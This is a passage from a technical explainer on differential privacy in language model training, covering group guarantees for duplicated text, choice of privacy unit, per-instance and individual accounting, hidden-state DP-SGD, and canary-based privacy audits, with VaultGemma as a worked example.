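Humphries and colleagues say that differential privacy still holds. They changed the membership inference game so that "present" and "absent" no longer correspond to neighbouring datasets. In their extreme example, all n records in a training set are identical, and the best bound on the likelihood ratio rises from e^ε to e^(nε).

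They tested the census models on 2,500 new people with the same mix of men and women as the training set. The models were about as accurate on these people as on the training set, especially at low ε, so a loss-based attack would probably have classified many of them as members too. This suggests that the attacks were detecting a kind of person more than particular records.

That can still be a serious leak. If an attacker knows that one hospital supplied all the training data, identifying that hospital reveals something about every patient there. But if a tester drew the non-members from a different source by mistake, the same high score reveals little about the model.

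### Groups of records

The guarantee does extend to several records at once, but it gets weaker. Take any attack, and let p₀ be the probability that it answers "present" when none of k particular records is in the training data. Add the records one at a time, and let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_k be the probabilities after each addition. Every addition produces a neighbouring dataset, so

Φ⁻¹(p₁) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p₀) + mu, Φ⁻¹(p₂) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p₁) + mu, and so on.

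Chaining the k inequalities gives

Φ⁻¹(p_k) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p₀) + k·mu.

A mu-GDP algorithm is therefore k·mu-GDP for any group of k records. Dong and colleagues prove this, and also that no better general rule exists. The noisy count reaches this limit, because 1,000 posts move it exactly 1,000 times as far as one post does.

The GDP parameter grows faster with copies of a record than with repeated releases. Eight releases that are each 0.25-GDP combine to √8 × 0.25, or about 0.71, because each release has its own noise and some of it averages out. Eight copies of a record in a single 0.25-GDP release share the same noise, so their effects add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2.

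| Copies of the record | Combined mu | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.23% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.48% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 14% | 37% |
| 12 | 3 | 46% | 75% |

A guarantee that looks strong for one record becomes weak if the training data contains eight copies of it, and almost worthless with twelve. Duplication also raises the highest possible chance of extraction. For a nine-digit number with a baseline chance of one in a billion, that maximum is about 4.5 in a billion with one copy and 3.2 in 100,000 with eight.

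These are upper limits, and a real training run may leak less. Once a model predicts a passage well, further copies produce small gradients and change the weights less.

### VaultGemma's repeated documents

*VaultGemma* explains that the developers deliberately repeated some documents in the model's training data by sampling more heavily from some sources than from others. For most sources, a document entered fewer than three times.

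A standard rule, which *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) quotes, turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record into a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for k records. For a sequence that appears seven times (k = 7), VaultGemma's published values become ε = 14 and δ of about 0.0009. Because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, this guarantee places practically no limit on membership inference at an FPR of 1 per cent.

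The group theorem requires a mu that holds at every FPR, and VaultGemma has no small mu of that kind. The theorem therefore doesn't justify multiplying the central-limit estimate of mu for one sequence, about 0.047, by seven. Doing so would give 0.33, which would limit the TPR to 2.3 per cent at the same FPR.

The sampling process gives a better argument. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* describes a direct calculation for groups, in which the number of copies in each batch is random and the noise has to hide a shift of up to that many clipping lengths. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) is devoted to this problem. For VaultGemma, any two of the seven copies would share a batch in only about one training run in 300. The seven copies therefore behave almost exactly like one record with seven times the sampling rate. Because the central-limit formula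 is proportional to the sampling rate, 0.33 is a reasonable estimate at ordinary FPRs, but it is unreliable at very low ones, where the single-copy estimate also failed.

Long documents are more exposed because each one spans several records. A document of 5,000 tokens takes up five or six sequences, so seven copies make 35 to 42 records. The combined mu is then roughly 1.6 to 2.0, and the limit on the TPR at 1 per cent FPR rises to between 25 and 36 per cent. This is the worst case, in which every part of the document moves the weights in the same direction. If the parts moved the weights in unrelated directions, mu would grow with the square root of the number of parts, to about 0.8.

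The figure of seven also covers only repeated sampling of the same document. A press release or a licence can appear on hundreds of websites, and each copy counts as a separate document.

### Near-copies and the meaning of membership

Inexact copies can also reinforce one another. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each. For each passage, they inserted the original and nine versions with some tokens replaced into a public-domain book. They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion weights on the books.

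They then tested how well an attack could distinguish the original passages from 100 similar passages that were not in the training data. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the book contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy of the original | 0.59 |
| Original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
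| Original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Adding nine near-copies with four changed tokens raised the attack's AUC almost as much as adding nine exact copies. If the attack's scores followed two normal distributions with the same spread, the AUCs for one copy and ten exact copies would correspond to mu values of about 0.3 and 1.8. This is a sixfold increase, while the group rule allows a tenfold one. The comparison is rough because the training was not private and the AUC averages over different passages.

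Near-copies are also common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined sequences with exact duplicates in The Pile, a public collection of training text, and found that almost 30 per cent of them also had a near-copy with no more than four tokens changed.

This limits the usefulness of the label "member". An eleventh version of one of these passages, which the researchers never put in the book, would strictly be a non-member. The model would probably still give it a low loss, and an attack that called it a member would score a false positive. If a test contains many such non-members, the attack looks weak and the model looks private, even though the model has learned nearly all of their text.

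Range membership inference instead tests whether the training data contained any record within some distance of the target, which is often closer to what a worried author wants to know. The answer can depend on many records, so if k of them lie within the distance, the limit is k·mu. The tester must also choose how to measure distance and how large it can be, and counting changed tokens will not detect a secret retold in different words.

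### Choosing a larger record

A developer can avoid some of these problems by making the record larger. The choice changes what the same mu protects.

| Record | What the guarantee hides | What it can leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One stretch of text | A document that fills several sequences |
| Document | One email, article or post | A fact the author mentions in many emails |
| Author | Everything one person wrote | Emails that other people sent to that person |
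| Author and recipients | The content of everything one person sent or received | What other people wrote to each other about that person |

Two values of mu are comparable only if they use the same kind of record and the same definition of neighbours. Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions*, point out that a guarantee for adding or removing a record hides how many records there are, whereas a guarantee for replacing one doesn't. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm that is mu-GDP for adding or removing may be only 2·mu-GDP for replacing.

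The choice between treating each email or each author as one record matters most for people who write a lot. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender wrote 2 of them, the average was 13.2, and the busiest sender wrote 5,049. If the training algorithm were 0.1-GDP for a single email, the mu for all of a sender's emails together would be 0.2 for the median sender and 505 for the busiest.

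They compared two ways of giving all senders the same guarantee. One keeps at most k emails from each sender and adds enough noise to hide any group of k emails. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, samples senders instead of emails, averages the gradients of several emails from each sampled sender, and clips the average. Each sender then counts as one record in the privacy accounting.

They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights and measured its perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

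| Data and method | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Enron, at most k emails per sender | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Enron, user-wise DP-SGD | 33.4 | 28.3 |
| Book summaries, at most k per book | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Book summaries, user-wise DP-SGD | 27.3 | 27.0 |

The two methods did about equally well. Without noise, user-wise training reached 18.6 on the Enron emails and 24.1 on the book summaries, where a record was everything about one book. Privacy therefore worsened results a lot on the emails and fairly little on the summaries. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of protecting whole senders from the effect of privacy in general, because no run protected single emails at the same ε.

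Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, made a similar comparison with hundreds of thousands of users. They found that sampling users was significantly better when the privacy requirement was strict or computing power was plentiful, although sampling individual examples did better in some settings.

Some theoretical methods are meant to protect users with less noise if each user's records are independent draws from the same distribution. Chua, Huang and colleagues checked one of these methods, which would help only if most users' average gradients lay within about a tenth of the clipping limit of one another. In both datasets, the average gradients were about ten times that far apart.

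An email can contain information about its recipients as well as its sender. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) therefore attributes each email to its sender and all its recipients. It guarantees that the trained model would be nearly the same if the text of every email any one person sent or received were replaced. This guarantee doesn't hide who wrote to whom.

This protection requires discarding data, because the developer has to select a set of examples in which nobody appears more than k times. Each email selected counts towards the limit for everyone on it. Ganesh and colleagues tried this on 1.9 million scientific abstracts, attributing each to all its authors. Their method kept about 370,000 abstracts, or roughly a fifth, with a limit of two per author, and about 476,000 with a limit of three. A much slower method that searched for the largest possible set found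 only about 1 per cent more, so the loss comes mainly from the limit itself.

The selection also favours abstracts with few authors. Compared with a random selection of the same size, this bias harmed the model as much as dividing ε by about 1.4 or more.

### Secrets that belong to no single record

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that no choice of record is right for text. In their main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children, then tells Charlie that she is getting divorced. Removing everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's messages about the divorce, and removing every conversation she took part in would still leave the one between Bob and Charlie.

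In another of their examples, from the Enron emails, an employee sends his wife's social security number to a colleague. She didn't work there, so she isn't an author or a recipient, and a guarantee for authors would protect her husband's messages rather than the number itself.

Brown and colleagues also reject the idea that information is less private when more people share it. About 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of confidential financial documents, for a year before publication, yet the material remained just as sensitive. But the differential privacy guarantee weakens with every record that mentions a secret. Treating the whole secret as one record would require someone to identify every sentence that refers to it, and differential privacy is attractive partly because it avoids deciding what is sensitive.

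Their argument shows that the everyday reading is wrong, though they accept that the theorem is unaffected. The guarantee can still be useful for a shared secret if mu is small enough to allow some repetition. At VaultGemma's estimated 0.047 per sequence, about 20 sequences can mention a secret before the combined mu reaches 1. Alice's divorce might well appear in fewer than that. If the journalists had written ten emails each, and each email were one record, the combined mu would be about 140.

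### What the remedies cost

Deduplication reduces the number of copies. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a small share of web text is repeated a very large number of times, so removing exact copies helps most where the group guarantee is weakest. Deduplication is much less effective against near-copies. Many developers remove only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and Shilov and colleagues evaded that threshold by spreading four replacements evenly through each passage. A filter for similar wording would still miss Bob's question about custody.

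Deduplication can also invalidate the privacy proof. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes this point about filters that run before DP-SGD and demonstrates an attack on such a system. Suppose a filter drops any text that closely resembles an earlier one, and an attacker publishes 100 texts that each resemble the target but not one another. The filter drops all 100 if the target is in the data and keeps them all otherwise. Adding or removing the target therefore changes the input to training by 101 records, so a 0.1-GDP training algorithm guarantees only 10.1-GDP for the whole process. A correct guarantee has to cover the filter as well.

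Protecting larger records takes more noise, because there are fewer of them to sample from. Suppose someone could sort VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences by author and found 12.7 million authors with 1,000 sequences each. If each batch contained as many authors as it now contains sequences, the sampling rate would be 1,000 times higher. With the original noise multiplier of 0.61, the central-limit formula gives a mu of about 47. Reducing mu to 0.5 would require a noise multiplier of about 26. Nobody could sort most web text this way, because it is often unclear who wrote a page, let alone whom it concerns.

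Other definitions of privacy deal with dependence directly. Humphries and colleagues mention Pufferfish, a framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in which the developer specifies which facts to hide and which patterns of dependence to allow for. The protection is only as good as that specification, and it can require a lot of noise. In the forum example, the noisy count hides whether one post is in the data. Hiding the presence of the whole forum equally well would take noise with a standard deviation of 10,000, on a count of about 50,000.

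No definition of a record can hide everything that many records share, because a language model has to learn from shared patterns. DP-SGD treats a rule of grammar and a widely shared secret the same way, since both recur across records. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train public models only on text that people intended for the public, and fine-tune on a person's private text only for that person's own use. That would exclude much of the web, where leaked emails and other people's addresses are as easy to collect as encyclopaedia articles, and someone would still have to work out what each author intended.

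## A guarantee about the training algorithm and what it says of one released model

Suppose Alice's forum post is a single record, nobody copied or quoted it, and the developer trained a model with mu = 1. The problems with repeated text no longer apply. Alice wants to know what an attacker can learn about her from the one model that was released, but mu doesn't measure this directly. It limits how much her post can affect the probabilities of all the models that training could have produced.

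### Why a set of weights has no mu

The FPR and TPR that mu limits are averages over the randomness of training. In DP-SGD, this randomness comes from the choice of records for each batch, the noise and usually the starting weights. On the one model the developer released, an attack gives a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

Mu can't be a property of a file of weights, because two programs with different mu can output the same file. One program might ignore its training data and always output that file, so it is 0-GDP. Another might output the file if Alice's post is in the data and an empty file if it isn't, so it has no finite mu.

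Putting a leaky model inside the first program would not make the model private, though. Someone had to train the model before writing the program, and a correct guarantee has to cover that training too.

The random choices must also stay secret. Software usually generates them from a short starting number called a seed. If the developer published the seed, an attacker who knew the other records could rerun the training with and without Alice's post and see which run reproduced the released weights.

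### How much evidence one model contains

A single model has a likelihood ratio for Alice's post, which is how many times more probable that model was with the post in the training data than without it. In the reference problem for mu-GDP, the attacker sees one number x, and the log-likelihood ratio is mu·x − mu²/2. If the record is present, x comes from N(mu, 1), so the log-likelihood ratio comes from N(mu²/2, mu²). If the record is absent, x comes from N(0, 1), so the log-likelihood ratio comes from N(−mu²/2, mu²).

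When mu = 1 and the record is in the training data, the median likelihood ratio is 1.6, which is weak evidence of presence. In 31 per cent of training runs the ratio is below 1 and wrongly favours absence. The ratio exceeds 20 in about 0.6 per cent of runs when the record is present and in about 0.024 per cent when it is absent.

The table shows how this changes with mu for a record that is present. The last two columns give the attacker's belief that the record is present, if that belief was initially 50 per cent.

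| mu | Median ratio | Chance of a ratio above 20 | Median belief | Belief exceeded in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 5 in a billion | 53% | 72% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6% | 62% | 90% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 31% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 90 | 69% | 98.9% | 99.99% |

The 0.6 per cent is exact for the reference problem, but another algorithm with mu = 1 can protect the record slightly less. Suppose it draws x and publishes only whether the ratio was above about 15. It is still 1-GDP, because post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee. With the record present, it publishes "above" in 1.4 per cent of runs, 20 times as often as without the record, so the attacker gets evidence of 20 to 1 in those runs. No 1-GDP algorithm can exceed 1.4 per cent at 20 to 1, because the higher TPR would lie above the Gaussian limit.

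VaultGemma's published ε and δ give a similar limit. For one training sequence, let p be the probability that training produces a model with a ratio of at least 20 for that sequence. Training without the sequence produces a model in the same set with probability at most p/20. The (ε, δ) guarantee then gives p ≤ e²·p/20 + δ, so p is at most about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Summing this bound over 12.7 billion sequences shows that a run like VaultGemma's produces evidence of 20 to 1 or more for an average of at most about two of its training sequences.

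### Who can rely on the guarantee

The attacker multiplies the prior odds of membership by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. A ratio of 20 raises a prior probability of 50 per cent to about 95 per cent, but raises one of 0.1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. The prior must include everything the attacker knows from other sources, such as whether the developer collected the rest of the forum.

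Before the release, Alice can use mu to decide whether to contribute her post, and a regulator can use it to decide whether to allow the training. If mu is 1, there is at most a 1.4 per cent chance that the release will multiply the odds of her membership by 20 or more.

After the release, the ratio is a fixed number, even if nobody can compute it. Someone who knows nothing about how this particular run turned out can still use the 1.4 per cent to describe their own uncertainty, as they would with a card dealt face down. An attacker who has tested the model can't use that figure to dismiss the result. If the model reproduces a long passage from Alice's post, the low probability of this under mu = 1 is a reason to suspect that the post had copies in the data or that the claimed mu was wrong, and it doesn't make the output less revealing.

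The 1.4 per cent also doesn't apply to records chosen because of the result. With a million records and mu = 1, the expected number with evidence of 20 to 1 or more could be as high as 14,000. An attacker who could compute all the ratios would start with those. Similarly, if a developer trains ten 1-GDP models on the same data and releases the one that fits the data best, the guarantee has to cover all ten. By the composition rule, mu for the whole procedure is up to √10, or about 3.2.

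### Measures for one dataset, record or outcome

The bound mu holds for every dataset and every record, so it can greatly overstate the risk to Alice. Researchers have proposed several more specific measures, which differ in what they hold fixed. But the more a measure depends on the data, the more its value can reveal about that data.

| Measure | Dataset | Record | Result of training | Can the developer publish the value? |
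|---|---|---|---|---|
| mu-GDP | Any | Any | Random | Yes, if it depends only on the training settings |
| Per-instance privacy | Fixed | Fixed | Random | Not directly |
| Ex-post privacy | Any | Any | Fixed | Only if the guarantee covers the value too |
| Ex-post per-instance privacy | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Not directly |
| Individual accounting | Any | Fixed | Random | The shared limit, but not each person's value |

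*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) compares training on a specific dataset with and without one specific record, such as Alice's post. If the model can learn everything in the post from the other records, her per-instance privacy loss may be tiny. This loss is still an average over training runs, so it doesn't describe a single model.

Ex-post privacy instead depends on the result the algorithm produced. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, combine the two ideas by fixing the dataset, the record and the result. Their measure is the absolute value of the log-likelihood ratio, which is very close to what Alice wants to know about the released model.

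However, publishing the ex-post loss can reveal the data that the noise was added to hide. Redberg and Wang give an example in which a developer publishes a count plus normal noise, then tells a woman who isn't in the dataset her ex-post loss. Suppose the true count is 412, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the published count is 405.3, which makes her ex-post loss 0.072. From the published count and her loss, she can calculate that the true count is either 412 or 397.6. It must be 412, because a count is a whole number.

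Redberg and Wang's solution is to publish a function, computed with added noise, that anyone can apply to their own data to get a bound on their privacy loss. They developed it for models with a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, such as logistic regression. Neural networks don't have convex training losses, and nobody can compute the exact likelihood ratio for a language model's final weights either.

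*Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) treats an ex-post ε as part of the algorithm's output, because releasing it may also reveal private information. It also finds that one common ex-post definition, which allows a small probability of failure, is not immune to post-processing. That is a serious weakness for a language model, since most people see only replies computed from the weights.

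### Individual accounting with GDP

Individual accounting uses the fact that many gradients are shorter than the clipping limit. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela, 2022) keeps a separate running total for each record. In the simplest case, where every record takes part in every step, a record with a clipped gradient of length ‖g‖ has a mu of ‖g‖/(σC) for that step. The software sums the squares of these values and drops the record from training before the total would exceed a limit B².

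With σ = 10 and B = 1, a record whose gradients always reach the clipping limit uses 0.01 of its budget per step, so it can take part in 100 steps, while a record whose gradients always have a tenth of that norm can take part in 10,000.

Each gradient depends on the weights, which depend on the noise in earlier steps, so the mu for a future step is random. To handle this in their proof, Koskela and colleagues track what an attacker could learn from the steps so far plus one imaginary Gaussian release that uses up the rest of the budget. They show that, on average, replacing part of the imaginary release with the next real step never helps the attacker, so the whole procedure is B-GDP.

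The accounting is also tighter than an earlier version based on Rényi differential privacy. In one example with σ = 100, the newer accounting allowed 495 training steps for the same ε, compared with 420 under the earlier version.

The limit B is safe to publish because the developer sets it in advance, but a person's running total depends on their data. Feldman and Zrnic (2020) point out in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* that, because of this dependence, a bound on an individual loss isn't a formal guarantee by itself. If a hospital published the totals, an unusually high one might indicate an unusual medical record.

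In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) compute an ε for each record in a particular training run, using the lengths of that record's gradients along the sequence of models the run produced. Most records had a much smaller ε than the worst case. But on CIFAR-10, the average ε for the class that the model classified worst was 44 per cent higher than for the class it classified best.

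Koskela and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicted medical conditions from hospital records. The patient groups with the most accurate predictions also had the strongest privacy. Dropping records that had used up their privacy budget made privacy more equal across groups but accuracy less equal, because the dropped records were the ones that were hard to predict. With well-chosen training settings, dropping them barely improved overall accuracy.

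### Whether hiding the training steps helps

Privacy accountants compute mu for an attacker who sees every training step. If releasing only the final weights reduced the risk, the true mu of a run could be lower than the computed value.

For convex losses, the privacy loss of the final model can be much lower than the bound from the usual accounting. Two runs that are slightly apart don't move further apart when they take the same gradient step, and fresh noise gradually hides the difference between them. Under some further assumptions, the final model's privacy loss stops growing after enough steps, whereas the usual bound keeps growing.

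In a neural network, a small change to the weights can lead training to a different local minimum, and later steps can enlarge the difference. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs an extreme case, a non-convex loss whose gradient at each step computes the likelihood ratio from the latest noisy update, adds it to a running total and stores the total in the next weights. The final model then reveals exactly as much as all the steps together. No theorem can therefore show that hiding the steps improves privacy for every loss.

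Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, tested less artificial cases by training image classifiers. They inserted a maximum-length gradient that always pointed along a single weight, then looked only at that weight in the final model. When they inserted the gradient at all 250 steps, their attack matched the accountant's limit, so hiding the steps gave no protection. The attack fell short of the limit when they inserted the gradient only every 5th or 25th step.

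To see whether a better attack could close this gap, they simulated a worst case with a single weight. The target record affected only the first step. After that, the other records pushed the weight up if it was above a threshold and down if it was below. These pushes preserved all the evidence from the first step when the batches were large compared with the noise. With small batches, some of the evidence faded, but the rest remained however long training continued.

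VaultGemma was trained with batches of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. These settings are far into the range where the other records could preserve the evidence of one record's membership. Ordinary text is unlikely to have this effect, but a worst-case guarantee must cover the possibility.

Two proofs rule out such cases by adding assumptions. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, show that privacy loss levels off without convexity if the training algorithm moves the weights back into a bounded region after every step. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, prove a similar result if the gradient changes gradually as the weights change. The sudden reversal in Cebere and colleagues' simulation would violate this condition.

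In Chien and Li's analysis of smooth losses, a step can multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ηL, where η is the learning rate and L is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. For a convex loss the factor is at most 1, so the bound levels off sooner and at a lower value. Chien and Li don't claim that neural networks generally meet their condition, and Cebere and colleagues consider a bounded region unrealistic for large networks. Neither proof gives VaultGemma a smaller mu.

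Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, give an estimate instead of a proof. They treat the loss as linear, so a record's gradient is the same at every step and the final weights reveal only the sum of the steps. The record shifts that sum by C for each batch it enters, or about qTC in total, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σC√T. When T is large, this is close to a Gaussian problem with mu ≈ q√T/σ. For VaultGemma the estimate is 0.021, less than half of the 0.047 from the central-limit formula. It is lower because an attacker who sees only the sum can't pick out the few steps that reveal the most.

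They compared this method with attacks on Gemma 2 models that they had fine-tuned on a collection of conversations. The three runs used different batch sizes.

| Batch size | ε from the usual accounting | ε from the linear estimate | ε implied by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The usual ε more than tripled from the largest batch to the smallest, but neither the linear estimate nor the attack's result changed much. This suggests that the usual accounting exaggerates the risk of small batches when an attacker sees only the final model. But the attack's numbers may also have been low because the attack was weak, since the researchers had not tried to find the best test records for language models. They also built artificial examples in which the true leakage exceeded their estimate, including one in which it reached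 the full limit of the usual accounting.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that attacks have come close to the accountant's limit in some settings, even when only the final model is available. Hiding the training steps may well give Alice extra protection, but the developer can't lower the published mu to reflect it.

### Uses of the data outside the accounting

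The guarantee also depends on when the privacy accounting starts. *VaultGemma* describes a guarantee for the 1,024-token sequences that the developers produced by sampling and packing documents. If removing one document before packing shifted the boundaries of all the later sequences, the training sets with and without that document would differ in far more than one sequence. The effect on any attack would probably be tiny, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

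The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, raises a similar problem. VaultGemma uses the same 256,000-entry tokeniser as earlier Gemma models, and its developers describe this tokeniser as non-private. A string usually needs to be common to get its own entry, so one person's post is unlikely to affect the vocabulary. If it did, the tokeniser could split many other documents differently.

VaultGemma's developers also filtered the data to remove some personal information and unsafe text. A filter that judges each document separately does not invalidate the proof, because adding one document to its input adds at most one to its output. But comparing documents during filtering can break the guarantee, as in the attack on deduplication. Modi and colleagues prove that some filters can safely use information from other records, provided it comes only through a privately trained model.

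The choice of training settings can reveal something too. VaultGemma's developers chose its settings by fitting curves to the results of many trial runs, including seven with different learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. The published ε and δ are for the final run. If a developer does the trial runs on the same private data, a full guarantee has to include them. Seven trial runs and a final run that are each 0.5-GDP would have a combined mu of up to 1.4. This probably overstates the risk, since the developer publishes only the chosen settings and the final model. But if the trials had no privacy protection, the whole procedure would have no proved mu.

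When a developer uses DP-SGD to fine-tune a model pretrained without differential privacy, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorised private text during pretraining, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase it. The developers of VaultGemma, citing Tramèr and colleagues, warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. In Steinke and colleagues' experiment, for example, the guarantee of ε = 8 covers the conversations used to fine-tune Gemma 2, but not the web pages it was pretrained on.

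Finally, the code may not do what the proof assumes. VaultGemma's software splits each batch into 64 rounds and adds part of the noise in each. The variances of independent noise add, so each part needs a standard deviation of σC/8 for the total to have a standard deviation of σC. A programmer who divided by 64 instead of 8 would add an eighth of the intended noise. The model would probably perform better as a result, so its performance would be unlikely to reveal the error.

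*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) examines four public programs whose training steps differ from the version of DP-SGD that their claimed guarantees are based on. Developers can look for such errors by attacking their own software, although passing one test doesn't prove that the code is correct.

The guarantee for the original training data still holds after further training on unrelated data, because post-processing preserves it. But if a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on its patients' letters, those letters get no such guarantee unless the hospital also uses differential privacy in that training.

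## Estimating mu by attacking models with planted test records

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on how much training can reveal about a record, while an audit gives a lower limit. The auditor creates test records, called canaries, and adds a random half of them to the training data. The auditor then attacks the trained model to guess which canaries were included, checks the guesses, and calculates the smallest mu consistent with the attack's success.

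### One audit from start to finish

An audit with 1,000 canaries goes like this:

1. The auditor draws all the canaries from one source, for example by ending 1,000 ordinary sentences with a random rare word.
2. The auditor tosses a fair coin for each canary and adds it to the training data on heads.
3. The developer trains the model.
4. The auditor gives every canary a score, whether or not it was in the data. A simple score is the model's loss on the canary with the sign reversed, so that a well-predicted canary scores high.
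5. The auditor picks a threshold and answers "present" for every canary that scores above it.
6. The auditor compares the answers with the coins, which gives a TPR and an FPR.

Suppose 500 canaries went in and 500 stayed out. Of those that went in, 248 score above the threshold, and so do 5 of those that stayed out. The TPR is 49.6 per cent, the FPR is 1 per cent, and the estimate is

mu = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR) = −0.01 + 2.33 = 2.32.

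These rates would be impossible with a smaller mu. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses the same kind of score and rules out LiRA and RMIA for audits with a single training run because both rely on shadow models.

The canaries left out of training are the control group. They show how often the model gives a high score to text it never trained on, which is the FPR. Ordinary training text has no such group, because text the developer didn't collect usually differs from it in date, source or subject, and an attack may detect that difference instead of membership. Canaries avoid this problem because a coin flip decides which ones enter the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) calls this random assignment the key statistical assumption behind standard audits. Because each canary's flip is independent, random assignment also avoids the problem of the forum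 posts that entered the data together.

### From an estimate to a lower bound

The figure of 2.32 is a point estimate that depends heavily on the number of false alarms. With two instead of five, it would have been 2.64. To claim that mu is at least some value, the auditor has to allow for chance by replacing the measured TPR with the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data, and the measured FPR with the highest.

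In the example, the TPR is at least 45.1 per cent and the FPR at most 2.3 per cent, each with 97.5 per cent confidence. Together they give a lower bound on mu of 1.87 with 95 per cent confidence. If the true mu were below 1.87, an audit like this would give a bound that high at most one time in 20.

The calculation treats each canary as a separate trial and assumes that the auditor fixed the threshold in advance. If the auditor instead tries every threshold and reports the highest result, that result is partly due to chance. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the threshold with one set of canaries and measuring the error rates with another.

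The number of canaries also limits what an audit can show. An attack that makes no mistakes has an infinite point estimate, but the lower bound stays finite:

| Canaries in each group | Lower bound on mu from a perfect attack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 |
| 3,000 | 6.1 |

### Many training runs or one

The older way to audit uses one canary and many training runs, half with the canary and half without. Each run has its own noise, so the trials are independent. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, note that such audits have closed the gap between the lower bound and the proved limit, but often need thousands of runs. That many runs would be too expensive for a large language model.

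Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries in a single run. Other researchers had already tested several canaries at once, but without proof that the resulting error rates were valid. All the canaries share one model, so if the noise in that run happened to expose them all, 1,000 correct answers would provide little more evidence than one lucky trial. The group rule would cover this case, but its guarantee weakens with every canary added.

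Their proof avoids the group rule by taking the coins one at a time, holding fixed the trained model and the results of all the earlier coins. The training sets with and without the next canary are neighbours, so under ε-differential privacy, seeing the model can change the odds on that coin by a factor of at most e^ε. Because the coin was fair, the auditor's guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), however the earlier guesses turned out. The auditor is therefore no more likely to get at least a given number of guesses right than if each guess were an independent toss with that probability of success. With a nonzero δ, the auditor adds a small chance of failure that grows with the number of canaries. The coins must be independent, but the canaries may affect one another in any way during training.

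When ε is about 1.1, an auditor can expect to get at most 75 per cent of guesses right. An auditor who gets 75 out of 100 right can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at least 0.7. With 750 out of 1,000 right, that lower bound rises to 0.98.

Steinke and colleagues audited training on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. They used white-box access, meaning the auditor sees the weights after every step and can insert any gradient. Each canary's gradient pointed along a single weight, a different one for each canary. For proved upper bounds on ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, their audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, which they acknowledge makes the true confidence lower than stated.

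Much of the gap comes from how the method converts guesses to ε, because a single (ε, δ) pair allows far more leakage than a Gaussian algorithm produces. With ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even the best possible attacker on a Gaussian algorithm is right only 68 per cent of the time, which proves that ε is at least 0.74. An auditor can raise this bound by guessing only on the canaries with extreme scores, but fewer guesses require a wider margin for luck.

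### Closing the gap to the proved value

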